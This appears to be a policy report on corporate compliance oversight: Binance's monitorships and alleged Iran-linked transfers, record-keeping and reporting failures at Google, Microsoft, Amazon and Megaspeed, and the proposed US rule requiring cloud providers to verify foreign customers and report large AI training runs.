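Under the settlement, Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, replace its chief executive and accept two outside monitors. It is still unclear whether this made the company more reliable at detecting and reporting illegal transactions. In February 2026 journalists reported that Binance's own investigators had traced more than $1 billion from the exchange to entities tied to Iran, and that Binance had then dismissed several of the investigators. Binance denies dismissing anyone for reporting possible sanctions violations. US prosecutors are investigating the company but have announced no new charges against it.

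### The monitors and their powers

The US authorities had chosen both monitors by mid-May 2024. The Justice Department selected the consulting firm Forensic Risk Alliance for three years, and the Treasury selected the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell for five, so the terms should end in 2027 and 2029. In May, the Office of Rep. Casten (2026) published a letter in which ten House Democrats described the arrangement to the monitors and both departments. The Justice Department's monitor is Frances McLeod, a founding partner of Forensic Risk Alliance, and FinCEN's is Sharon Cohen Levin, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell.

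Both monitors have to judge whether Binance has improved its controls against money laundering and sanctions evasion. Levin's team has access to Binance's books and records and sends periodic reports to US regulators. Having two monitors offers some protection, because a company would have to hide a problem from both. But they report separately, according to Weiss (2026) in *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors*, so one may not know what the other has found.

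In practice, a monitor's main power is to ask questions. If the company refuses to answer, the monitor can complain to the agency that chose the monitor, but only the agency can threaten a penalty. The House members cited press reports that Binance had blocked many of Sullivan & Cromwell's earlier requests, and asked whether it had since handed over what the firm wanted on the Iran-linked transfers. Binance also reportedly set up an office to deal with the monitors. Such an office can get documents to a monitor faster, but it also makes it easier for the company to control what the monitor sees, because everything can go through one place.

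The suspended $150 million that FinCEN can still collect is only about 3.5% of the $4.3 billion. The Justice Department has a stronger threat, because a company that breaches a plea agreement generally risks prosecution for the conduct the agreement settled.

Almost none of the monitors' work is public, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks, letters from Congress and court filings. The House members asked for a copy of the latest report to the regulators. McLeod and Levin did not respond to Weiss when the Iran allegations were in the news. Their silence is weak evidence of neglect, because the settlement makes their reports confidential and they may have told the authorities everything. The lookback stops at the end of 2022, so it covers nothing that happened under the monitors.

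### More than $1 billion to Iran-linked entities

Schwartz and Weiss (2026) published the first detailed account, *Binance fires top investigators who claim to have uncovered evidence*, in *Fortune*. They relied on several anonymous sources and internal documents they had seen. Investigators in Binance's compliance team had found that entities tied to Iran received more than $1 billion through the exchange from March 2024 to August 2025, an average of over $55 million a month. The money moved as Tether, a stablecoin, on the Tron blockchain. The period began about four months after Binance pleaded guilty, and the monitors were in place for most of it.

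Binance had invested in compliance by then. In 2023 it hired Noah Perlman, a former US prosecutor, as chief compliance officer, and it recruited investigators from police forces around the world. In November 2024 it said it would increase its full-time compliance staff by 34%, to 645, by the end of the year. Its staff did trace the money, which is a sign of progress given that an earlier chief compliance officer had helped to hide US customers.

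Later accounts gave larger figures. According to the letter from Rep. Casten's office, Binance reportedly processed $1.7 billion in transfers from accounts tied to Chinese clients to wallets linked to Iran-backed groups such as the Houthis in Yemen. Investigators also identified 2,000 Binance accounts based in Iran, and Binance's chief executive reportedly declined to act on them. If this is true, it is in one way more damaging than the transfers, because those accounts belong to Binance's own customers, whereas stopping a transfer to an Iranian wallet requires Binance to work out who controls the wallet.

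Many of the allegations concern Blessed Trust, a Hong Kong payments company. In one passage, the House members attributed the whole $1.7 billion to it. EconoTimes' *Binance Investigators Link $1.7 Billion in Transfers to Iranian Wallets*, published on December 2, 2026, attributes about $1.2 billion of it to four accounts associated with the company. A payments company can move money for clients the exchange has never met, just as payment firms at Danske's Estonian branch moved money for clients the bank had never met.

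According to EconoTimes, investigators also linked $34 million in transfers to an account that was in a Thai citizen's name but that Blessed Trust's chief executive could use. They believed that payments to Chinese police and for Zhao's personal expenses came from the same account. EconoTimes does not give its source, so the claim deserves less weight than those in *Fortune*. A day earlier, the same site covered a report that Binance's records linked an unnamed executive to transfers involving parties tied to drug trafficking, Iran or North Korea. It gave no amount or transaction details, which makes the report hard to assess.

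### The dismissals and Binance's reply

The investigators described their findings in internal reports. According to Schwartz and Weiss's sources, Binance dismissed at least five of them, starting in late 2025. Several had led special or global financial investigations, and at least three had come from law enforcement in Europe and Asia. The reporters could not establish why Binance dismissed them, and the former employees declined to comment. At least four senior compliance staff also left or were pushed out within about three months. Perlman planned to leave later in 2026, though a source said this was unrelated to the dismissals. EconoTimes instead reported that four investigators left after losing some or all of their access to internal systems.

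Robert Appleton, a lawyer who led Iran and sanctions cases at the Justice Department, told *Fortune* it was "rather shocking" that this had happened under a monitorship.

Binance first said it could not comment on individual personnel cases and that employees who breach company policy can be dismissed. After the article appeared, it added that it had not fired any investigators for reporting potential sanctions violations. It also said an internal review, with legal advice, had found "no evidence that Binance violated applicable sanctions laws". According to EconoTimes, the company says its relationship with Blessed Trust ended in January.

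In these statements Binance denies breaking the law, but it does not deny that the transfers took place. The sanctions offence in its 2023 plea concerned trades between US users and people in Iran, whereas a transfer from a Chinese company to an Iranian wallet may not involve any Americans. Binance's denial could therefore be correct even if its investigators' findings about the transfers were accurate. It would still have to explain whether the controls that let the money through were the ones it had promised to build.

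### The pardon and the campaign to shorten the monitorships

Political appointees run the agencies that decide how long the monitorships last. According to the House members, Binance reportedly urged the Trump administration in 2025 to remove the monitors or shorten and narrow their work. A Binance spokesperson said the company was "fine-tuning the rules" without loosening controls.

Other companies were also getting relief from monitoring at the time. Weiss cites a 2025 Reuters report that the Justice Department had paused its corporate monitorships during an informal review. In March 2025 a judge granted the department's request to end its monitorship of Glencore, a mining company involved in a foreign bribery case, and the department later dropped its requirement that Boeing have an independent monitor. Some critics consider monitorships expensive or ineffective, so a general retreat from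 them does not necessarily reflect favouritism towards Binance. The Justice Department's monitor was apparently still at Binance in late September 2026, when *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) described the exchange as under a court-ordered monitor.

President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The pardon covered Zhao's guilty plea but did not end Binance's obligations. Before the pardon, Zhao's team had hired lobbyists in Washington, and Binance had helped World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, launch the stablecoin USD1. Citing press investigations, the House members wrote that Binance had written the code for USD1 and held $4.7 billion of it, or 87% of the coins in circulation. A fund backed by Abu Dhabi had also used USD1 for a $2 billion investment deal with Binance. The members called these ties "obvious conflicts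 of interest" and suggested that they explained the weak enforcement of the settlement.

None of this proves that Trump pardoned Zhao in return for Binance's help. The pardon could still weaken deterrence, because a company that expects political connections to protect it has less reason to fear a suspended fine or a complaint from its monitor. The House members' suspicion should also be weighed against what the same administration's Treasury and prosecutors have done in 2026.

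### What US authorities have done in 2026

In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Justice Department was investigating Iran's use of Binance to evade sanctions. The House members could not tell from the report whether prosecutors were investigating Binance itself or only its users. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked both agencies about the monitors in April, and a group of Senate Democrats led by Adam Schiff also pressed for updates, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*.

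The Treasury had become more active by early May and had sent Binance a letter. Bloomberg Law's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026) cites a person familiar with the letter, who said the Treasury had asked for records and interviews with employees to investigate potential sanctions violations. Binance replied publicly that it was committed to cooperating with the monitor and welcomed "constructive feedback". Since the Treasury's monitor already had a right to Binance's books and records, the letter may mean that the monitor was not getting everything it needed, or only that officials wanted to question employees themselves.

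In September federal prosecutors in Manhattan filed a civil claim to take more than $61 million in cryptocurrency, as Hindustan Times' *US moves to forfeit over $61 million in cryptocurrency* (2026) reported. They alleged that Iran had used cryptocurrency to launder over $1.5 billion in illicit oil money, and that two Chinese entities had funnelled the proceeds to Iran through trading accounts at Binance. Blessed Trust is probably one of the two entities, because the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP lists it among the keywords of its report *EUA acusam empresas chinesas de branquear receitas de petróleo iraniano* (2026).

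A civil forfeiture claim is a case against property. The government has to show that the money is more likely than not connected to a crime, but it does not have to charge anyone. In this claim, the government makes allegations that had previously come from leaks, but it does not accuse Binance of an offence. Prosecutors are seeking about 4% of the money they say the scheme moved.

A week later a source told Reuters that prosecutors were investigating Binance in connection with sanctions on Iran. The Manhattan office and the Justice Department's criminal division were leading the inquiry, according to the Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post published as *Binance under US investigation for alleged Iran sanctions violations*. Bloomberg News had reported that investigators were examining whether Binance knowingly allowed trading that violated the sanctions. Both offices declined to comment.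 Binance said it had zero tolerance for sanctions violations and cooperated fully with law enforcement.

The various sums probably overlap heavily, so adding them would count much of the money more than once.

| Amount | What it measures | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over $1 billion | Money received by entities tied to Iran, March 2024 to August 2025 | Binance's investigators, in Schwartz and Weiss |
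| $1.7 billion | Transfers to a group of Iranian wallets over two years | Binance's investigators, in EconoTimes |
| $1.2 billion | The part of the $1.7 billion tied to four Blessed Trust accounts | Binance's investigators, in EconoTimes |
| Over $1.5 billion | Iranian oil money allegedly laundered using cryptocurrency | Manhattan prosecutors, in Hindustan Times |
| Over $61 million | Cryptocurrency the government wants to take | Manhattan prosecutors, in Hindustan Times |

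On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance. Five days later, Binance (2026) said that it would cover the whole loss and that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. The theft is evidence about the company's security and has no direct bearing on whether it acts on suspicious customers.

### Did monitoring fail, or did managers override it?

If the leaked accounts are accurate, Binance's investigators did their job and its managers overrode them. The company would have continued one of its worst practices from before 2023, when staff often recognised criminal money and nobody reported it. The dismissals, the restricted access and the alleged decision to take no action against 2,000 Iranian accounts support this reading.

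The size of the flows suggests that monitoring failed too. According to EconoTimes, four accounts sent about $1.2 billion to Iranian wallets in two years. Transaction monitoring should have flagged such accounts early, yet the transfers in the *Fortune* report continued for 18 months. Binance may have a partial defence, because analysts sometimes connect a wallet with Iran only after the money has passed through it. If nobody could reasonably have known in 2024 whose wallets these were, the delay is only weak evidence that the monitoring software failed.

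Binance's managers could also have ignored a problem that its software had caught too late. Or Binance could be right that it reviewed the transfers, took legal advice, ended its relationship with Blessed Trust, and dismissed staff for other reasons. It ended the relationship in January, which fits this version, although that was about five months after the period the investigators had examined.

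Binance's alert log would help decide between these explanations. It should show when the software first flagged the Blessed Trust accounts and how staff responded, and the records of Binance's analytics tools should show when the wallets were first labelled as Iranian. If alerts came early and someone closed them without good reason, or if managers refused investigators' requests for restrictions, then managers overrode a working system. If the wallets were already labelled but no alert came until the investigators began looking, the monitoring failed.

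The dismissals need to be checked separately, by comparing the date Binance opened each disciplinary case with the date of that investigator's report and finding out whether the company had dismissed other employees for the same breach of policy.

It also matters when Binance told its monitors about the transfers. The House members asked Sullivan & Cromwell when it first learned of them. If Binance disclosed them before the press reported them, that is good evidence that it now reports unwelcome findings to the authorities. If the monitor learned of them from a newspaper, Binance had withheld a major finding from a firm with a right to see its books. Outsiders can trace the transfers on Tron's public ledger, but Binance holds the alert log and the personnel files. Prosecutors may be the first to make some of this evidence public, because they would have to show what Binance's managers knew,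 and when, to prove that it knowingly allowed the trading.

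## When cloud companies lost records or reported late

No cloud company has a long record of reporting on its customers' AI training, so the closest evidence is how these companies have handled other duties. Courts order them to hand over customers' data, customers rely on them to keep security logs, and sanctions law requires them to know who their customers are. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have each failed in at least one of these duties, mostly through accident or neglect. Staff of a Microsoft subsidiary in Russia deliberately hid who some customers were, but they were selling software licences. No court or regulator appears to have established that a cloud company deliberately misreported who used its AI processors, although US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, over possible export-control crimes.

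### Google: photographs deleted during a legal dispute

On July 6, 2016, a US federal agent served Google with a warrant for data connected with BTC-e, an illegal cryptocurrency exchange. Google handed over only part of the data, and a user deleted some of the rest during the legal dispute that followed. *Stipulation and Joint Request to Close Matter Administratively; Order* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, includes an attachment with the facts that Google and the government later agreed on.

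Eight days after Google received the warrant, a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about Microsoft, that warrants of this kind did not reach data stored outside the United States. The ruling came from a different circuit and did not bind the California court that had issued Google's warrant, but Google decided to follow it everywhere. This was difficult because Google's network automatically moved pieces of data between locations for speed and reliability, so the company could not always tell which country a file was in. Its existing tools for answering legal requests collected data from servers everywhere and saved it in the United States, which Google thought would go beyond what the warrant allowed. From autumn 2016 to spring 2017, Google built tools that took location into account.

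When Google first produced data, in September 2016, it told the government that the response was partial. In November it explained that it was withholding any data it could not confirm was in the United States.

More seriously, Google failed to keep everything it was withholding. In May 2017 it took steps to preserve the remaining data, but these did not cover photographs, because it had not yet built a tool that could preserve them without bringing them into the country. Nobody noticed the omission. In October 2017 a judge ordered Google to preserve everything the warrant covered, and Google said it would. A user then deleted six photographs. Google could not determine whether some other kinds of data had also disappeared in the ten months between receiving the warrant and May 2017, so the full loss is unknown.

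Google told the government about the deletions in August 2018, three weeks after prosecutors announced they would investigate whether data had gone missing and whether the loss was criminal contempt. It later agreed that its reading of the Microsoft ruling, the litigation, inadequate tools and human error had together caused the loss. Nothing in the agreed facts suggests that Google wanted to lose the data.

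In an earlier, separate case in 2014, Google acknowledged that it had not responded completely to legal requests and that some of the data no longer existed. It then enlarged its law enforcement compliance unit and shortened its response times. The 2022 settlement also covers "similarly situated investigations" that Google had disclosed, in which data was or may have been lost, so the 2014 case and the BTC-e warrant were apparently not the only ones.

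### What Google agreed to in 2022

The Justice Department called the settlement a "first-of-its-kind resolution", according to Reuters' *Google agrees to compliance reforms to prevent search warrant data loss* (2022). Google paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. It estimated that it had already spent more than $90 million improving how it responds to legal requests, and the government accepted that no further payment was warranted.

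Several of the terms address the cause of the loss. Google must identify the products whose data the government requests most, connect them to its legal response tools and test whether those tools produce accurate and complete results. When it launches a product that will generate relevant data, it must work out how it will answer legal requests for that data. It must also record why it missed any deadline set by a court or grand jury, except for some very short deadlines.

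Google also had to hire an "independent compliance professional" for three years. The government could object to Google's candidate for lack of independence or expertise, and the court would settle any disagreement. This role is much weaker than that of the monitors at TD Bank and Binance. Google wrote the reports on its own programme, and the compliance professional checked and certified that they were accurate. The professional could not see any user data, which protects users' privacy but made it impossible to compare what Google produced for a particular warrant with what it held. Evidence that responses were complete therefore had to come mainly from Google's own tests.

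If Google did not substantially comply, the government's only remedy under the agreement was to extend it once, by two years. Google's final report was due around November 1, 2025, and the government then had 45 days to seek an extension. The reports are confidential, like those on TD Bank and Danske Bank.

### Microsoft: a service that kept running while its logs went missing

Companies use security logs, which record events such as sign-ins, to spot intruders and reconstruct what they did. In September 2024, Microsoft failed to collect some of its cloud customers' logs for more than two weeks.

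This kind of failure is easy to miss. A small program called an agent collects events on each machine, stores them briefly and uploads them to a central platform, where customers' security tools can read them. If an agent stops uploading, people can still sign in and open their files, so nobody complains. Agents usually have limited space for unsent events, and when it fills up they overwrite the oldest ones, so a delay becomes a permanent loss. In the log, an hour of missing events can look like a quiet hour. To tell the two apart, the provider has to count events where they occur and compare the total with the number that arrive.

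Microsoft's agents failed when uploading log data. The failure began at about 23:00 UTC on September 2, according to a Microsoft incident review quoted by CISO2CISO. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* traces it to a botched fix for a limit in the logging service. Microsoft detected the bug on September 5 and introduced a temporary workaround, according to Ferreira's summary of the review in *Multiple Services*. But the main gap lasted until September 19, and some services had problems until as late as October 3. The affected products included Entra, which manages customers' identities and sign-ins, and the security product Sentinel. In a customer notice reported by Business Insider, Microsoft said that the fault "only affected the collection of log events" and did not result from a security breach.

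Microsoft knew about the bug well before many customers did. It notified them through its administration portals. *Multiple Services* (2024), cloudscout.one's archived record of one notice, gives a creation date of October 3, four weeks after Microsoft detected the bug. Only a global administrator or someone with a special privacy role could open the notice. A customer's security analysts might therefore have relied on incomplete logs for weeks without knowing it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Microsoft vice president John Sheehan said the company had rolled back the change and informed all affected customers.

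All the available evidence points to an accident. A similar gap had occurred before. Microsoft (2020) reported that an incident in August 2020, which took more than two and a half days to resolve, might have left gaps in the monitoring data of a very small percentage of customers in all its public regions.

A cloud company would probably notice sooner if it stopped recording how many processors a customer used, because it needs that information to bill the customer. Details recorded only for a regulator would be more like security logs, because losing them would not interrupt the service or reduce revenue. The regulator might also have no way of knowing that they were missing.

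### Amazon: 362 transactions reported late

Amazon's case is the closest to a bank's failure to file reports. When the United States imposed sanctions on Crimea in December 2014, the Treasury's sanctions agency, OFAC, issued a licence that let companies wind down their business there until February 1, 2015. A company that used the licence had to report its transactions within ten days of finishing the wind-down.

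Amazon reported 245 transactions on time, on February 13, 2015, but reported another 362, about 60% of the total, well after the deadline, according to OFAC's settlement notice (2020). The late reporting cancelled the permission for those 362 transactions, so otherwise lawful sales became apparent violations.

An incomplete report can be harder to detect than a missing one. OFAC had reason to expect a report from Amazon and received a list of 245 transactions, but the list would not have shown that it omitted most of them. OFAC learned about the others because Amazon disclosed them. The notice does not explain why Amazon had missed them, but the disclosure suggests an oversight rather than an attempt to hide anything.

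The same settlement covered failures in Amazon's automated sanctions screening between 2011 and 2018. The software did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea" because it recognised neither the city of Yalta nor that spelling of Crimea. It also failed to flag some orders for delivery to Iranian embassies, and in several hundred cases it missed people whose names and addresses matched the sanctions list exactly. These orders went through screening, unlike much of the activity at TD Bank, but the screening did not analyse all the relevant data.

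The orders were worth about $269,000 in total, and most were for cheap retail goods. The case is therefore evidence about Amazon's compliance systems in general, but it provides little evidence about its cloud business, which has different customers and keeps different records.

### Microsoft in Russia: customers under false names

OFAC (2023) found that Microsoft and its subsidiaries had committed 1,339 apparent sanctions violations between July 2012 and April 2019, involving about $12.1 million in software and services. More than 100 of the customers were on the sanctions list or otherwise blocked.

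Much of this was neglect. Microsoft sold software licences through distributors and resellers, and in some sales programmes it did not obtain complete or accurate information about the final customers. When it had a customer's name, address and tax number, its screening system did not combine these details across its databases. The system also missed sanctioned companies' names in Cyrillic or Chinese script, even though many customers in Russia and China wrote their names that way. It also missed companies that were not on the sanctions list themselves but were at least half owned by someone who was.

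Some employees of Microsoft Russia even falsified a customer's identity. The United States had sanctioned Stroygazmontazh, a Russian oil and gas company, in 2014, and Microsoft's screening initially rejected a Stroygazmontazh subsidiary as a customer. The employees then arranged orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes similar conduct in 2016 and 2017. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, maintains the Entity List of organisations that generally cannot receive US technology without a licence. One of them was a Russian state institution involved in building the Kerch Bridge to Crimea. Microsoft Russia employees ordered software for it in the names of parties not on the list. For a state company that builds warships for the Russian navy, extra software licences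 were added to agreements with unlisted affiliates. Microsoft admitted this conduct in its settlement with the bureau.

OFAC found no evidence that Microsoft's US offices or management had known what was happening in Russia, whereas Binance's senior managers had directed staff to disguise US customers. Microsoft reviewed past transactions on its own initiative, found the violations and disclosed them. More than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers analysed the correspondence, and the company dismissed or otherwise disciplined the employees involved. OFAC still concluded that Microsoft had shown "reckless disregard" for US sanctions, because the company had reason to know about the prohibited sales.

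In this case, Microsoft's head office could have sent the government a false report without knowing it. If regulators had asked in 2017 for a list of Microsoft's Russian customers, the company could have handed over what its database contained, including the pseudonym. To find the real customer, a regulator would have needed information from outside Microsoft's sales records, such as where customers activated the software or who paid the reseller.

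### Megaspeed: an unfinished investigation into AI processors

Megaspeed rents out Nvidia processors for AI work and operates data centres in countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia. The US government suspects that restricted processors may have been diverted through it, but has not publicly established that any were.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June they inspected the company's premises with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation. The statement, issued on November 16, 2026, mentions no charges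 against the company.

The suspicion arose partly because US officials had noticed, according to Tom's Hardware, that the number of chips imported did not match the number Megaspeed's disclosed data centres could hold. Officials could make this comparison without Megaspeed's customer records. It does not prove smuggling, since a company might have spare chips in storage or data centres it has not announced.

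Customer records alone might not have revealed a violation. Megaspeed's clients included the Chinese company Alibaba, but US rules allowed companies to rent chips to Chinese customers for use outside China (Thairath Online, April 2026). Investigators therefore needed to know where the chips were as well as who was using them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since tightened the rules by requiring overseas data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

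On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, cutting it off from US-made semiconductors (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing also covers six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The government cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but the rule does not say that any diversion occurred (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*).

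Singapore's police found no offence but gave Huang a warning and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Their investigations continue. Nvidia has repeatedly said there is no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A reliable count could show whether any processors are missing now but not who had used them, and the law firm leading it works for Megaspeed.

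Other recent US cases mostly concern people accused of smuggling the hardware itself. The two departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the current administration. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports, for example, that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over servers made by Super Micro Computer and alleged that the group had used fake equipment to deceive a US inspector. If the allegation is true, inspectors can be misled even when they check equipment in person.

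A company behind Thailand's national AI effort is suspected of having helped in that scheme, with Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). Alibaba denied any involvement, The Edge Singapore reported. The allegation is again about where servers went, not about false records of cloud use.

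### What the failures cost, and what the companies did well

The penalties were tiny for companies of this size. The table compares each penalty with the company's reported revenue for the year it settled, which was about $386 billion at Amazon, $283 billion at Google's parent Alphabet and $212 billion at Microsoft.

| Settlement | Cost to the company | Statutory maximum | Time to earn the same amount in revenue |
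| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, 2020 | $134,523 penalty | $1,038 million | 11 seconds |
| Google, 2022 | No fine; more than $90 million already spent on compliance | None stated | Just under 3 hours |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $3.33 million in combined penalties | $404.6 million for the OFAC part | 8 minutes |

OFAC's penalties were so low partly because of how it calculates them. For violations that a company discloses voluntarily and that OFAC does not consider egregious, the starting point is half the value of the transactions. Amazon paid that amount, and Microsoft paid half of its own starting point. This method gives companies a good reason to disclose violations, as both did. But it also bases the penalty for a late report on the price of the goods, regardless of how much the missing information might have mattered to the government. A company that finds a violation also has to pay for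 lawyers, investigations and new software, which can easily cost more than the penalty, and Google's $90 million was far more than either fine.

Amazon and Microsoft deserve credit for finding and reporting violations that the government might never have discovered. TD Bank, by contrast, did not disclose the failures that led FinCEN to investigate it. Self-disclosure is limited evidence, however, because it leaves out the violations that companies missed or chose not to report.

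Google, Microsoft and Amazon also answer many routine legal requests and publish transparency reports that count them. Google's report gives the share of requests for which it produced at least some data. This indicates how often Google cooperates, but not whether its answers were complete. A response that left out six deleted photographs would still count toward that share if it included other data.

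## What cloud providers would be asked to record and report about AI training

No US rule in force appears to require a cloud company to tell the government when a customer trains a large AI model. The Commerce Department came closest in January 2024, when it proposed that US providers identify their foreign customers and report the largest training runs those customers carried out. It has not finished the rule, but the proposed text shows in detail what a government might ask a cloud provider to record.

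### From hackers to AI training

The proposal began with Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, which Trump issued in January 2021. He invoked emergency powers to deal with foreign hackers who use US cloud services. Hackers can rent a server, attack from it and quickly move to another, sometimes through a foreign reseller that does not know who they are. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US providers would verify the identity of foreign customers.

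President Biden added AI training in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order directed the department to require a report whenever a foreign customer used a US provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to people who rent through foreign resellers. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, during training.

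Both orders led to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed on January 29. It would apply to US firms that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. The department counted about 25 core providers, or as many as 1,837 firms if every US telecommunications reseller also resells cloud services. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers would not count as US providers, so it is unclear how much of an American company's overseas business the rule would cover.

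### Identifying the customer

Each provider would need a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the places from which the customer would use the service. It would also have to record the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit. It would have to do the same for the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it.

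The provider would then have to verify these details well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It could choose its methods according to the risk. The department budgeted $39 for each new account, or about 20 minutes of a manager's time. That may be enough to check a passport, but tracing the owners of a chain of shell companies usually takes far longer.

If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rule would not apply to the account. Foreign developers would therefore have a reason to look American, the reverse of the Binance case, where the company helped American customers look foreign. Some might not need to lie, because the rule counts any company organised under US law and any individual located in the United States as a US person. A large foreign company's US subsidiary might be exempt if no individual owned a quarter of it and the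 people who controlled it lived in the country.

Providers would have to keep the identity records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. This is meant to help law enforcement request the records, according to the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. Banks generally have to keep theirs for five years. But the requirement covers only evidence of who the customer was, not which chips they used, for how many hours or for what type of work, so a provider could apparently delete its usage data and still comply. It would probably keep bills for its own accounting, but technical data that might show what a customer was doing has less commercial value once the customer has paid.

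Every year the provider would certify that its programme met the standard, describe the tools it used to detect training runs, and state how many foreign customers' accounts it had not verified. The department could demand a copy of the programme within ten days, assess the provider's compliance and request an audit. Independent testing is compulsory for banks, but the department only asked for comments on whether to make audits compulsory for cloud providers.

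### The report on a training run

A provider would have to file a report within 15 days of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model, or within 15 days of learning of such a transaction. Deliberate ignorance would not excuse a provider from reporting, just as it does not excuse a bank, which must report when it has "reason to suspect". The rule defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the department could infer that awareness from a provider's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts.

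The report would contain:

- the customer's identity, including the ultimate beneficial owner, payment details and internet addresses;
- the estimated number of operations in the run;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the model of the main AI chip;
- how the customer protects the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and any serious security breach in the past four years.

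The provider must certify that all this is "true, correct, and complete". It can vouch for the information about the chips, but it would normally have to ask the customer about security breaches and could do little to check the answer. US banks were in a similar position when they asked Danske Bank about its controls in Estonia.

Foreign resellers would have 15 days to report to the US provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Providers would also have 15 days to answer follow-up questions and 15 days to correct a report after learning it was inaccurate when filed. But the rule does not require a final report once the run is over. If a customer used twice as much compute as planned, the provider would not have to correct an estimate that was accurate when filed, and the department might never learn the real total unless it asked.

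The department gave examples of less obvious cases. A US cloud company might invest in a foreign developer partly by giving it credits for computing time. If the company has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a covered model, it must report the deal. A run can also become reportable after it has started, for instance if changes to the training procedure give the provider reason to believe the model will meet the technical conditions.

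### Exemptions and penalties

A provider that set up its own programme to detect and prevent abuse of its services could apply for an exemption from the identification programme. The department would consider, among other things, whether the provider voluntarily helped law enforcement. The exemption would not cover the training report, so an exempt provider would still have to name foreign customers who trained large models, even though it would not have to run the programme that establishes which customers are foreign.

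The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If a customer paid $100 million for a training run, the provider could owe up to $200 million for failing to report it. Regulators seldom impose the full penalty. For example, Amazon paid about 0.01% of the statutory maximum in its 2020 sanctions case. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Lying to the department would also be a violation.

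### Objections, and the loss of Executive Order 14110

The proposal drew criticism even from people who shared its aim. The technology think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the department's methods would be ineffective. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) wrote of "fatal flaws" and warned of harm to internet companies and to users who value data privacy. In an earlier consultation, some respondents doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers, and others feared that foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

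In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took a position between these critics and the department. They supported customer identification as an important step, but advised the department to hold back the AI training provisions until allies had agreed to adopt matching rules. Waiting is reasonable if foreign developers can easily switch providers, but it would also let any reluctant ally delay the reporting requirement.

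On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed the department to require the training report and impose duties concerning foreign resellers. His 2021 order still supports the identification programme, so the department could in principle finish that part alone. It would probably need a new order or law to require the training report.

There is no sign that the department has done either part. In February 2026, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in the unofficial database FR Tracker, still listed the rule as proposed, with no matching final rule. The department does not appear to have formally withdrawn it since.

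### What is in force in late 2026, and whom it binds

Current US rules control the export of chips but do not require reports on AI training. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if those companies receive them in another country. The Commerce Department reaffirmed this in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a company that rents chips does not receive them, so renting remained a way around the restriction.

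Under the new rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

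The licence duty mainly affects chip sellers, but it can also apply to the company that runs the data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator needs a licence if it later switches its chips to serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

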